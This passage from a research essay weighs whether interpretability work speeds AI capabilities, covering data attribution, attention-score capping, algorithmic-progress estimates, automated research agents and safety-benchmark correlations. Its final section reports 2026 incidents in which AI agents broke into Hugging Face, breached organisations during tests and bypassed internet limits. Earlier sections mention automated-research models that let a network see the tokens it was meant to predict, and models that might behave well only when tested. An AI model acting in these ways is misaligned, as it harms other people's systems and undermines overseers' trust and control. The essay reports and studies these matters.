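Chen and colleagues then gave 2,000 of the most influential examples to a large language model, which described their patterns and wrote short programs to generate more text like them. Adding the generated text raised the induction score by between 10 and 16 per cent, measured at the end of the training period they studied. The patterns came from a model with 14 million parameters but also worked on one with 160 million, where they produced a gain of 9.8 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for patterns taken from the larger model itself. If this held for much larger models, a developer could use a tiny, cheap model to design their training text.

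The extra text added almost no capability, and the models given it did no better than the others at predicting ordinary text or recalling facts. The method also could not save much training time, because the heads formed within roughly the first 2,000 steps of a full Pythia run, which has 143,000. It would be far more valuable if it could make a skill that normally takes most of a training run develop earlier, but nobody has shown that it can.

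Chen and colleagues list cheaper training and the prevention of harmful mechanisms among the possible uses. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) takes up the second. It uses a set of readable rules to summarise when a small Llama model refuses a request, then estimates how each of 200 fine-tuning examples changes those rules. It also criticises the earlier method for identifying influential examples without explaining what they have in common.

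As with AlexNet, one paper contained both the explanation and the change to training. Under the proposed line, such a paper counts as training research because of its last experiments. But the analysis produced the list of influential examples, and anyone who read that list could have written the generating programs.

### Attention scores that grow until training fails

Researchers usually compare optimisers by training a model with each and looking at the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Adam, which had been used to train Gopher, with a variant called AdamW. The AdamW model reached a lower loss than the Adam model only about 80 per cent of the way through training, so a team that stopped its test halfway would have chosen the worse optimiser. The loss can show which run is doing better or that a run is failing, but engineers often have to look at the activations to find out why.

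One common fault is in the attention scores. A head computes its score for token j as

x_j = (q · k_j) / √d,

where q is a list of d numbers from the current token, called a query, and k_j is the key from token j. Nothing in this formula stops the queries and keys from growing as training goes on. Softmax then exaggerates the growth. At a score of 1,000, a change of 1 per cent in the query moves the score by 10, which multiplies that token's share relative to a token with a score of zero by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Nearly all the attention can jump from one token to another after a very small update.

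In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues at Google were training very large image transformers when, at around 8 billion parameters, the loss shot up after a few thousand steps. The attention scores had become enormous, and heads were giving almost all their weight to a single token. The team adopted a fix that other Google researchers had already proposed, which was to rescale every query and key to a standard size before multiplying them. If each is a d-dimensional vector of length √d, the score can't exceed √d, or about 11 when d is 128, apart from a scaling factor that the model learns. With this change, the team trained a model with 22 billion parameters.

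Moonshot AI had the same trouble with Kimi K2, a language model it released in July 2025. K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them at a time. Moonshot wanted to train it with Muon, a newer optimiser. The company says models learn more from each token with Muon than with AdamW. But in a smaller trial run, the largest attention scores soon passed 1,000. Rescaling the keys was impractical because K2 stores them in compressed form and does not write them out in full when people use the model.

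Moonshot's engineers limited the weights instead. After each update they looked up the largest score S that each head had produced. If S was above 100, they shrank the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys, in the simplest version multiplying each by

√(100/S).

For a head with a largest score of 400, halving both matrices lowers the score to 100. Moonshot reported that K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. The limit was needed mainly early in the run, and the scores later came down on their own.

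The engineers found the fault by measuring attention scores and then capped those same scores, so the measurement led almost directly to the fix. They were also the people who needed the training run to succeed. The measurement made a more efficient optimiser usable at very large scale, which is a clear gain in capability. It has no obvious use in safety, because a large attention score is no sign that a model is dishonest or dangerous.

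The proposed line handles this case well, because the engineers were watching a model during training in order to change how it trained, which is not post-hoc analysis. But people also read a network's activations to look for deception in a finished model, and a rule that treated all such reading as safe would have classed the engineers' work as safe too.

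## Whether lack of understanding is what limits more capable models

Moonshot's engineers could fix their training run as soon as they knew that the attention scores were growing too large. But much of the delay developers face has other causes, such as waiting for chips or for a long run to finish. Explaining how trained networks work can speed up progress only by saving the time people lose because they lack that explanation.

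Suppose a company needs twelve months to produce its next model, and spends two of them on experiments that a better understanding would have made unnecessary. Perfect understanding would cut the twelve months to ten, so the company would work 1.2 times as fast. If the wasted experiments took ten of the twelve months, it would work six times as fast. In general the largest possible speed-up is

1 / (1 − f),

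where f is the share of the time lost to ignorance. These figures are invented and nobody has measured f, but there is some indirect evidence about how large it has been.

### What researchers credit to the study of trained models

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much interpretability and analysis had influenced the rest of language research. Their definition of interpretability and analysis is broad enough to include studies of what happens during training, so some of the work they counted falls on the riskier side of the proposed line.

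The study's citation network contained 185,384 papers. It included every paper from the two main conferences on language processing between 2018 and 2023, the papers that these cited, and the papers that cited them. A random interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences had a 57.1 per cent chance of being cited more than a random paper on machine translation, and most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the field.

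A citation can be a passing mention, so the team also sorted 556 of the papers by hand, using titles and abstracts. Of these, 456 came from outside interpretability but had drawn heavily on one of its ten most-cited papers, and more than a third of the 456 proposed new methods. Many of the methods concerned social bias or choosing examples for a prompt. Work on architectures and the main training run was less common.

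Mosbach and colleagues also looked at the 50 most-cited papers outside the field, mostly datasets, models and methods that other people build on. According to labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar, 22 of these had drawn heavily on at least one interpretability paper and 28 had not. They conclude that the most influential work cites interpretability without being driven by it. This is probably right, but 22 out of 50 is high for a field said to have little influence on what gets built.

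Most of the 138 people who answered a survey in spring 2024 agreed that the previous five years of progress would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Of the five areas covered, they considered it least important for engineering large language models, where 31 per cent called it unimportant. For work on bias, 72 per cent called it very important. Respondents who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of research on it, gave it less credit than the others did.

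In the survey, "slower" could mean by a week or by three years. The survey left "progress" undefined on purpose, so one person may have had better translations in mind and another a fairer classifier. About two in five respondents were doctoral students, and only one was a practitioner in industry who did no research, so the survey provides little evidence about the companies that train the largest models. Respondents also could not know what they would have tried without a particular idea, even if they remembered where they got it.

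Citations have the same weakness. The designers of H3 cited the study of induction heads, although the recall tests they used had older roots. The network of papers also started from language conferences, so it left out the big machine learning conferences, LessWrong and Anthropic's blog posts unless a paper in the starting set was linked to them. Both methods are better at describing a typical paper than a rare one. Mosbach and colleagues themselves ask whether to judge a field by its average paper or by the few that stand out. If a few publications account for most of the risk, as Hobbhahn and Chan believe, the average paper is the less useful guide.

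### Plans to make the field more useful

Orgad and colleagues conclude from this study that interpretability has changed how people think about models more than how they build them. They give several reasons. Many studies look at small models predicting a single token, while people use large models to write long answers. Journals and conferences reward new methods whether or not anybody can use them. When researchers have compared ways of steering a language model, ordinary prompting and fine-tuning have often beaten methods from interpretability.

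They want this to change because they think people now improve architectures largely "through trial and error", which is wasteful. They add that what works in one model may not work in a larger one. Interpretability could show how each choice of data, architecture or optimiser affects the model, so designers would have fewer changes to test. They expect this to save labour and compute and to speed up progress. They also point to faults that persist or get worse as models grow, such as hallucination and the tendency to forget old skills when learning new ones. If more compute does not fix these faults, lack of understanding is a more plausible limit than lack of compute.

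This is a programme for the field, so it isn't evidence of what the field has done. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, is more useful for that. It argues that improvement by scale alone is running into bottlenecks and that developers should start repairing models "from the inside". It lists gains in reasoning and in handling several languages, and reductions in the cost of training and running models.

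Some of these reported gains are large. Researchers working on one fine-tuning method noticed that 1 per cent of a model's components could account for 99 per cent of the size of the gradient, so they updated only those components and saved a lot of memory. Another group trained a single steering direction and reported that the model reasoned as well as one whose weights had all been trained with reinforcement learning. Other researchers found the attention heads that retrieve facts from far back in a text. Only those heads need to keep the whole text in memory, so long documents take less memory to process.

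The survey also lists Nanda's study of grokking, which Mckernon had picked as an example of work too specific to help capabilities. Nanda found a measure that improves steadily while the ordinary test score is flat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers could use such measures to recognise when to continue a run that looks stuck. Mckernon did not foresee this use, though so far it helps only with the few tasks on which networks are known to grok.

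It is harder to say how much any of this adds to the most capable models. Most of the savings in the survey come from adapting or running a finished model, which makes existing abilities cheaper. Many rely on what Zhang and colleagues call magnitude analysis, which means finding which numbers in the network are large. An engineer can do that without understanding what the numbers are for. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that interventions often have side effects, and that tracing a behaviour to individual components becomes prohibitively expensive in models of more than 100 billion parameters. The leading companies' models are probably at least that big.

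Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap", in which capabilities have grown exponentially while understanding of what goes on inside the models has lagged behind. Their concern is safety, but the gap also shows that lack of understanding has not so far been an absolute barrier to building more capable models. If developers had needed to understand one generation of models before they could build the next, capabilities could not have advanced so far ahead of understanding. Developers may still have used more compute than they would have needed with better understanding.

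### Where a 22,000-fold saving came from

According to a 2024 estimate, better methods cut the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

The team began with the small changes that have accumulated since the first transformers, such as new activation functions, better ways of keeping numbers in range, and better optimisers. In a small transformer, most of these saved less than a factor of two each. Multiplied together, and with the move to transformers included, the savings should have reached a factor of 21.7, but when the team trained a model with all the changes, the saving was a factor of 7.9.

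They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and was the usual choice before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

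| Change | Compute saved by 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Because the savings multiply, the shares are shares of the logarithm. For the first row, log 352 / log 3,360 is about 0.72.

The second row is the correction that Hoffmann's group made to the earlier scaling law, so part of the saving came from fixing a mistake. The group found the correction by measuring trained models, without explaining how they worked.

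Gundlach and colleagues measure what each invention was worth and do not ask how its inventors thought of it. For transformers, the order of events gives part of the answer. People could not have found the design by taking trained transformers apart, and Barez and colleagues describe the influence running the other way, with the arrival of transformers setting off a wave of interpretability research. Someone could still argue that study of the older networks helped. Leaving that aside, it is possible to work out a generous upper limit for explained mechanisms. Suppose that every one of the other changes came from looking inside models, and so did the whole factor of 6.5 that separates 3,360 from 22,000. Together these make a factor of about 17, and

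log 17 / log 22,000 ≈ 0.28.

Even on this unrealistically favourable assumption, explaining networks would account for a little over a quarter of the progress up to 2023. The real share must be much lower, because most of the small changes have no known connection with interpretability.

These numbers are only a rough guide. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figure of 352 depends on extrapolating far beyond that size. The team ran no experiments on training data, where attribution methods might help most. It also counted only compute, so its figures miss the main benefit of some changes that saved little compute but made training more stable. The best-documented contributions of analysis are often similar. The limit on attention scores in Kimi K2 prevented a failure, and StreamingLLM kept a chatbot from breaking down in a long conversation, but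 neither would add much to a total of compute saved.

The period after 2023 is less clear. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score C for each of 179 models and related it to training compute F by

C = k log F + b,

where b stands for the quality of the methods. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k was about 0.168. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

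e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The leading models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year, so better methods accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement and extra compute for the rest. But estimates of the yearly saving range from 1, which would mean no progress in methods, to 50. The term b also includes the effects of everything except compute, such as better data and luck with settings, so it cannot show how much of the improvement depended on having an explanation.

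Gundlach's group believes that the savings from an invention depend on scale, but Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this. If they do, a designer who tests only small models may discard an invention that saves little in them but a lot in large ones. Testing everything in large models is expensive, and most people can't afford it. A theory that predicted which modest improvements will grow with scale would replace many costly trials, and the lack of one may well be holding developers back. Such a theory would not have to come from interpretability, though, because fitting curves to families of models may be enough.

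### What AI systems find by trying things

Trial and error now takes less human effort, because AI systems can do much of the work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a change to a training program, writes the code and tests how well the result performs. The best ideas from one round go into the instructions for the next.

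One of the two tasks was to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The starting program took 35.9 minutes. After ten rounds of 80 ideas each, Claude Opus 4.5 had cut this to 19.7 minutes. The best human entry in a public contest took 2.1 minutes. The other task was to improve a small model's mathematics by reinforcement learning. The search raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, just above the 68.8 per cent that the best student in a Stanford course achieved.

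The search had clear weaknesses. Two of the three models stopped finding improvements early. When the team used the results to train a fourth model to propose better ideas, its average idea improved but its best idea did not. By the end, 119 of every 128 proposals were one of two easy changes. During early development, models repeatedly changed attention in a way that gave the network access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

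Some of the ideas resembled those in recent papers that the models had not been given. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested mixing the previous two or three tokens into the current one before each attention layer. This is close to the smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues used to test their account of induction heads, though Si and colleagues compare it with a more recent design. The model might have worked the idea out itself or absorbed it from research literature in its training data. Nobody can tell which from the outside, so it is hard to say whether a system like this is working without human findings or using them without credit.

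*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) makes much more confident claims. It describes an agent that repeatedly edits a training program and stops unpromising-looking runs early. It reports better results than human experts on a small benchmark that fits on one graphics card, and predicts that the pace of discovery will come to depend on available compute rather than the number of human researchers. Both the results and the prediction come from the system's own developers. Their proof that the search reaches the best possible result applies only to programs that the agent's edits can reach, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent would come up with something as different from existing designs as the transformer was from the LSTM.

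In 2026, AI companies published estimates of how much of their own research their models now do. These estimates are all self-reported. They also do not show whether the successful ideas came from an explanation or from trial and error, so they are the wrong measure of whether lack of understanding limits more capable models.

### Faster use of findings, or less need for them

Cheap trials could make published explanations more dangerous. With the invented odds used earlier, a team that reads an explanation has a 1/25 chance of finding a change that works in a small model. A system that draws 50 separate ideas from the same explanation and tests them all has a chance of

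1 − (24/25)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

that at least one works. Only the step to a large model is left, with its one in five chance, so the explanation is now almost as easy to use as a published optimiser. The ideas of one model tend to be alike, as Si's experiments showed, so 0.87 is too high. Even so, automation removes most of the steps that had made analysis look safe.

The opposite argument is that systems able to test thousands of changes will no longer need explanations. Suppose that one in 500 blind guesses improves a small model, compared with one in 25 guesses guided by an explanation. For a person who tests one idea a week, the explanation reduces the expected wait from nearly ten years to about six months. For a system that tests 500 ideas a day, it reduces the wait from a day to a little over an hour, so hardly anyone would bother to keep the explanation secret or steal it.

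Both calculations can be right, because the value of an explanation depends on how much time and compute each trial takes. The explanation cuts the number of trials by a factor of 20, however fast they are. That saving is soon worth very little in small models, but it could be worth a great deal in large ones, where a single run can take weeks and use up much of a company's compute. Automation would then make explanations less valuable for finding improvements in small models and more valuable for choosing which of those improvements to try in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues expect this choice to be difficult, because small experiments are a poor guide to it.

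*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) reports on 1,773 architectures designed by an AI system. A language model judged where their components came from, tracing 51.7 per cent of the ideas to human research papers and 38.2 per cent to the system's analysis of its own earlier experiments. Among the 105 best designs, the shares were 48.6 and 44.8 per cent. The system evidently relied on human work, but the human papers contain designs as well as explanations of networks, and the judge did not separate the two. The system's own analysis was of experimental results, and analysing those does not require looking inside a network either.

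*When AI Designs AI* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It gave AI agents six design tasks, with and without a collection of human papers and code. The best human methods had an average rank of 2.67 among thirteen competitors, so agents beat them on at least one task. One agent that received no papers or code was still competitive, with an average rank of 5.17, although it had presumably learned a good deal about existing methods in training.

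To separate the two arguments, researchers would have to withhold only explanations. They could give one group of agents existing designs and code, and a second group the same material plus findings about how trained networks work. The findings would have to be newer than the agents' training data, or the first group might already know them. A third group could receive findings about an unrelated kind of network, to check whether any extra reading helps. All three groups would get the same compute, and the researchers would retrain the best designs at several larger sizes.

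If the second group's lead disappeared as the number of trials grew, and did not return in the larger models, findings would be becoming less important for capabilities, and publishing them would do little harm. If the lead persisted or grew with scale, lack of understanding would be limiting more capable models, and analysis would be riskier with automated designers than it was with human ones. The experiment would be cheap for small models, but settling the question would require the larger ones, which few organisations outside the leading AI companies could afford to train.

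## The proposal to judge each project by its aim and measured effect

Researchers have to choose projects long before anyone runs such an experiment. Stephen Casper, who had pointed out to Hobbhahn and Chan that more interpretable models tend to perform worse, also doubted that interpretability was the right category to debate. Basic insights can come from any part of the science of machine learning, so a debate about interpretability alone may leave out work that is just as risky. The category also includes projects with very different effects, such as fitting another probe and working out how transformers store features.

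Casper thought reverse-engineering might never matter much to engineers, for safety or capabilities. But RLHF was already "changing the world", and people in AI safety were only then asking whether it had been a good idea. The proposed line puts RLHF on the risky side, but it has the same fault as the category Casper criticised, because it treats a probe and a scaling law fitted to other people's models as equally safe. He advised looking at the particular project. He thought that if a project seems too risky to publish, researchers should often not do it at all, because other people can misuse or copy it.

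### Choosing projects by subject

The most detailed proposal for judging work by its aim is in the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the 2023 post about H3. The commenter who wanted researchers to concentrate on the values of AI systems compared two groups. Anthropic had tried to understand transformers in general, and its work had inspired new architectures. A group called Team Shard had tried to understand only values, and had found a way to steer models. The commenter concluded that a project's subject strongly influences who benefits from it. But two groups are a tiny sample, and the commenter wanted a more careful comparison.

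The commenter would also limit what researchers publish. A researcher could explore widely, provided she reported only the results that bear on her chosen safety problem. Some findings might help designers a great deal, such as a way to locate optimisation algorithms running inside a network. The commenter would share these only with alignment teams at AI companies and a trusted outside group.

The same person expected a solution to superposition to help alignment in the short term, but to do harm on balance if powerful AI was still far off. They did not explain why, but presumably designers would need time to turn the solution into better models. This view creates a difficulty for the proposal, because two researchers with the same aim could make opposite decisions about the same project if they disagree about when powerful AI will arrive.

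Research on a safety topic can also help capabilities. Another commenter worried about situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it. Safety researchers have good reason to study this, because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. But their findings might help someone build models with much more of it. Someone replying doubted that reverse-engineering would add anything, since ordinary tests of behaviour would probably give the same information more easily. If so, studying the topic carries the risk, whichever method researchers use.

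A third participant proposed developing models that are easy to interpret and so unlike the most powerful ones that improvements would not carry over. They suggested starting from the mathematics behind PageRank, a method of ranking web pages, but admitted they did not know how to replace deep networks with it. Someone replied that this was like building a very safe campfire next to somebody else's huge bonfire.

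### Showing risky results to a few people first

Hobbhahn and Chan would control who sees a result instead of which subjects researchers study. They describe four ways to release a result, each reaching more people than the last: a private document for a few trusted colleagues, a post on LessWrong or its sister site the Alignment Forum, a preprint, and a paper at a major conference. They think that, of the public options, the forums have the highest proportion of readers who care about alignment. Researchers would first share a potentially dangerous finding in a private document, but could publish a low-risk one widely.

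This plan relies on their claim that most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small community. If so, sharing a finding privately could help safety even when publishing it would do harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that open publication would bring adequate safety forward by six months and dangerous capability forward by eight, a net loss of two months for safety. If a private circle could provide 80 per cent of the safety benefit while only 5 per cent of the capability benefit leaked out, safety would come forward by 4.8 months and capability by 0.4, a net gain of 4.4 months for safety.

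Researchers cannot fully control who reads their work. Nanda's study of grokking circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. Private circles tend to exclude newcomers, and their members get less criticism from outside. James Payor imagined a website where authors would choose their readers, and where readers might promise in writing not to use the work to advance AI capabilities without permission, but he said he could not picture it working.

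Somebody also has to guess how risky a finding is before deciding who may see it. Hobbhahn and Chan advise anyone unsure to ask a more senior researcher.

### Measuring what a method does

Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather measure each project's effects. They want researchers to report a standard measure of ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet or the score in an Atari game, alongside the safety metric.

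Suppose that, among ordinary classifiers, each extra point of accuracy comes with two extra points on a test of noticing anomalies. One new method adds 10 points on that test and 0.1 of a point in accuracy. Another adds 12 points on the test and 6 points in accuracy. The gains beyond what accuracy alone would predict are

10 − 2 × 0.1 = 9.8 points for the first method, and
12 − 2 × 6 = 0 points for the second.

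The second method produces the higher safety score, but only by making the classifier better at everything.

Some safety researchers say they must advance capabilities to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems do not require this, and that the rest of the field will build more capable models without safety researchers' help. They are also sceptical of companies that give their good intentions as a reason to race ahead. They doubt that any company could count on keeping a large lead, and think the money spent on racing might do more good in safety research.

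A commenter on Soares's *Request*, apparently Hendrycks, accepted that people cannot easily separate safety from capabilities by argument, but thought they could do it by measurement. He complained that researchers were getting away with asking others to trust their intuitions.

### Separating tests of safety from tests of ability

*Safetywashing* applies this approach to benchmarks. The team behind it collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which gives a table B in which B_ij is the score of model i on test j. They then found the first principal component v, the weighting of the tests that spreads the models out as much as possible. Each model's capabilities score is

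c_i = Σ_j B_ij v_j.

One number can summarise a model's ability reasonably well if models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. In this case, a single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the scores.

The team then ranked the models by capabilities score and compared this with their ranking on each safety test, scored so that higher means safer. With n models and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

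ρ = 1 − 6Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with five models, where 5 is the highest rank.

| Model | Capabilities | Safety test X | Safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
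| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For test X, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For test Y, they add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. A company could probably raise its score on X just by building a more capable model, then advertise the higher score as progress in safety. The paper's title refers to this practice. More capability alone would probably not raise the company's score on Y.

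These are some of the real results.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −0.28 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Does not fall back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
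| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

For comparison, the average correlation between tests of ability was about 0.68. *Safetywashing* concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely track general ability. Stronger models did worse on some safety tests, so greater capability does not always make models safer.

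The formula used to score a test can matter as much as the test's subject. A well-calibrated model is right 90 per cent of the time when it says it is 90 per cent sure. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the sum of the calibration error and p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of answers that are right. A model that is always 90 per cent sure and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of more than 0.95 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

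Measurements like these might have raised a doubt about RLHF that a rule based on aims would not have raised. Christiano worked on RLHF for the sake of alignment, but MT-Bench results suggest that how well a model pleases people is closely correlated with its general ability. This correlation across models is only a hint, because it does not show that training a model to please people makes it more capable.

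### How far to trust the correlations

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, for example, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for their recent models. A researcher who measures safety with a single benchmark may therefore be measuring something else.

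The result also depends on which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. They compared how well models recognised the harmless records with their scores on the MMLU exam questions. The correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models but only 0.16 across 20. The five models in the invented example would be far too few to estimate the correlation reliably.

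Wang and colleagues also found a fault in R-Judge's main score, F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If a proportion π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

When π is 0.527, this score is 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, even though those five could partly tell safe from unsafe. A project could therefore make a model worse at judging safety and still report an improvement in safety by this measure.

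### Findings that have no score

*Safetywashing* does not cover transparency, because that area had no well-established benchmarks. Even with better benchmarks, this approach would be hard to apply to most explanations of networks. Researchers can test a new training method by comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it. But a finding about how existing models work leaves those models as capable as before, so researchers could not have predicted H3 by testing the models that Olsson and colleagues studied.

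Hendrycks and Mazeika call it simplistic to require every project to show that it reduces risk directly, because a better understanding of the problem or a stronger safety culture can also help. But to test for effects on capabilities, they recommend checking for gains on existing benchmarks. If a study can make AI safer by improving people's understanding, it can also make AI more capable in the same way, and benchmarks will not measure either effect when the study is published.

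### Whether researchers could have foreseen the design uses

A researcher who can't measure the effect of a finding has to predict it, which would have been difficult in the earlier cases.

| Finding | Use in design | Who proposed the use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in AlexNet's early layers | Smaller filters and stride | The same researchers | None |
| Image models overwriting patches | Registers | The same researchers | None |
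| Corrected scaling law | Size and training data of Chinchilla | The same researchers | None |
| Attention sinks | Extra softmax term in gpt-oss | The same researchers proposed a related design | Under two years |
| Induction heads | Recall tests and H3 | Other researchers | Nine months |

Where there was no delay, the finding and its use appeared in the same paper, so predicting the use took little foresight. In these cases, and in the case of attention sinks, asking whether the researchers intended to improve models would have worked well. But the table may make prediction look easier than it is, because a use is easiest to trace when the discoverers also proposed it.

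Induction heads are the exception, because a different group used the research for design. A rule of studying only values would have excluded the original research, and Hobbhahn and Chan's caution about foundational insights would probably have kept it private at first. However, both proposals date from after H3, so their success on this case is weak evidence that either would catch the next one.

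It is also hard to predict whether a particular study will be harmless. In 2023 Nanda said he would be pretty surprised if his grokking work proved directly useful for capabilities. Three years later a survey suggested a use for it in training, although his prediction may still turn out to be right.

Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products. If he is right, researchers can expect a deep theory of networks to be useful for design even when they can't say how. They would then have reason to be careful with the theory as a whole, but no way to pick out the dangerous parts.

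### Restrictions, pauses and accidents during tests

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause did not cover research on existing systems, and the letter called for more work on making them interpretable. But the pause also exempted smaller models, which researchers train to fit scaling laws and try out new layers. The restriction depended on how powerful the new system would be, which outsiders can check more easily than a researcher's aim.

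AI companies paused some work in 2026, but not along the proposed line. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training and halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause on "training, evaluation, and inference [running a model] with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Both companies stopped some work that would count as safe under the proposal, since testing a finished model does not change how anyone trains it. OpenAI's wording does not seem to cover reading the activations of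 a model that has no tools.

They had good reason to include testing. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

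These tests could do harm even if nobody learned anything from them, because they involved running a capable model with tools and a route to other people's computers. Training can carry the same danger, and the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause happened during a training run. Fitting a probe to already recorded activations doesn't carry this danger, because the model isn't running.
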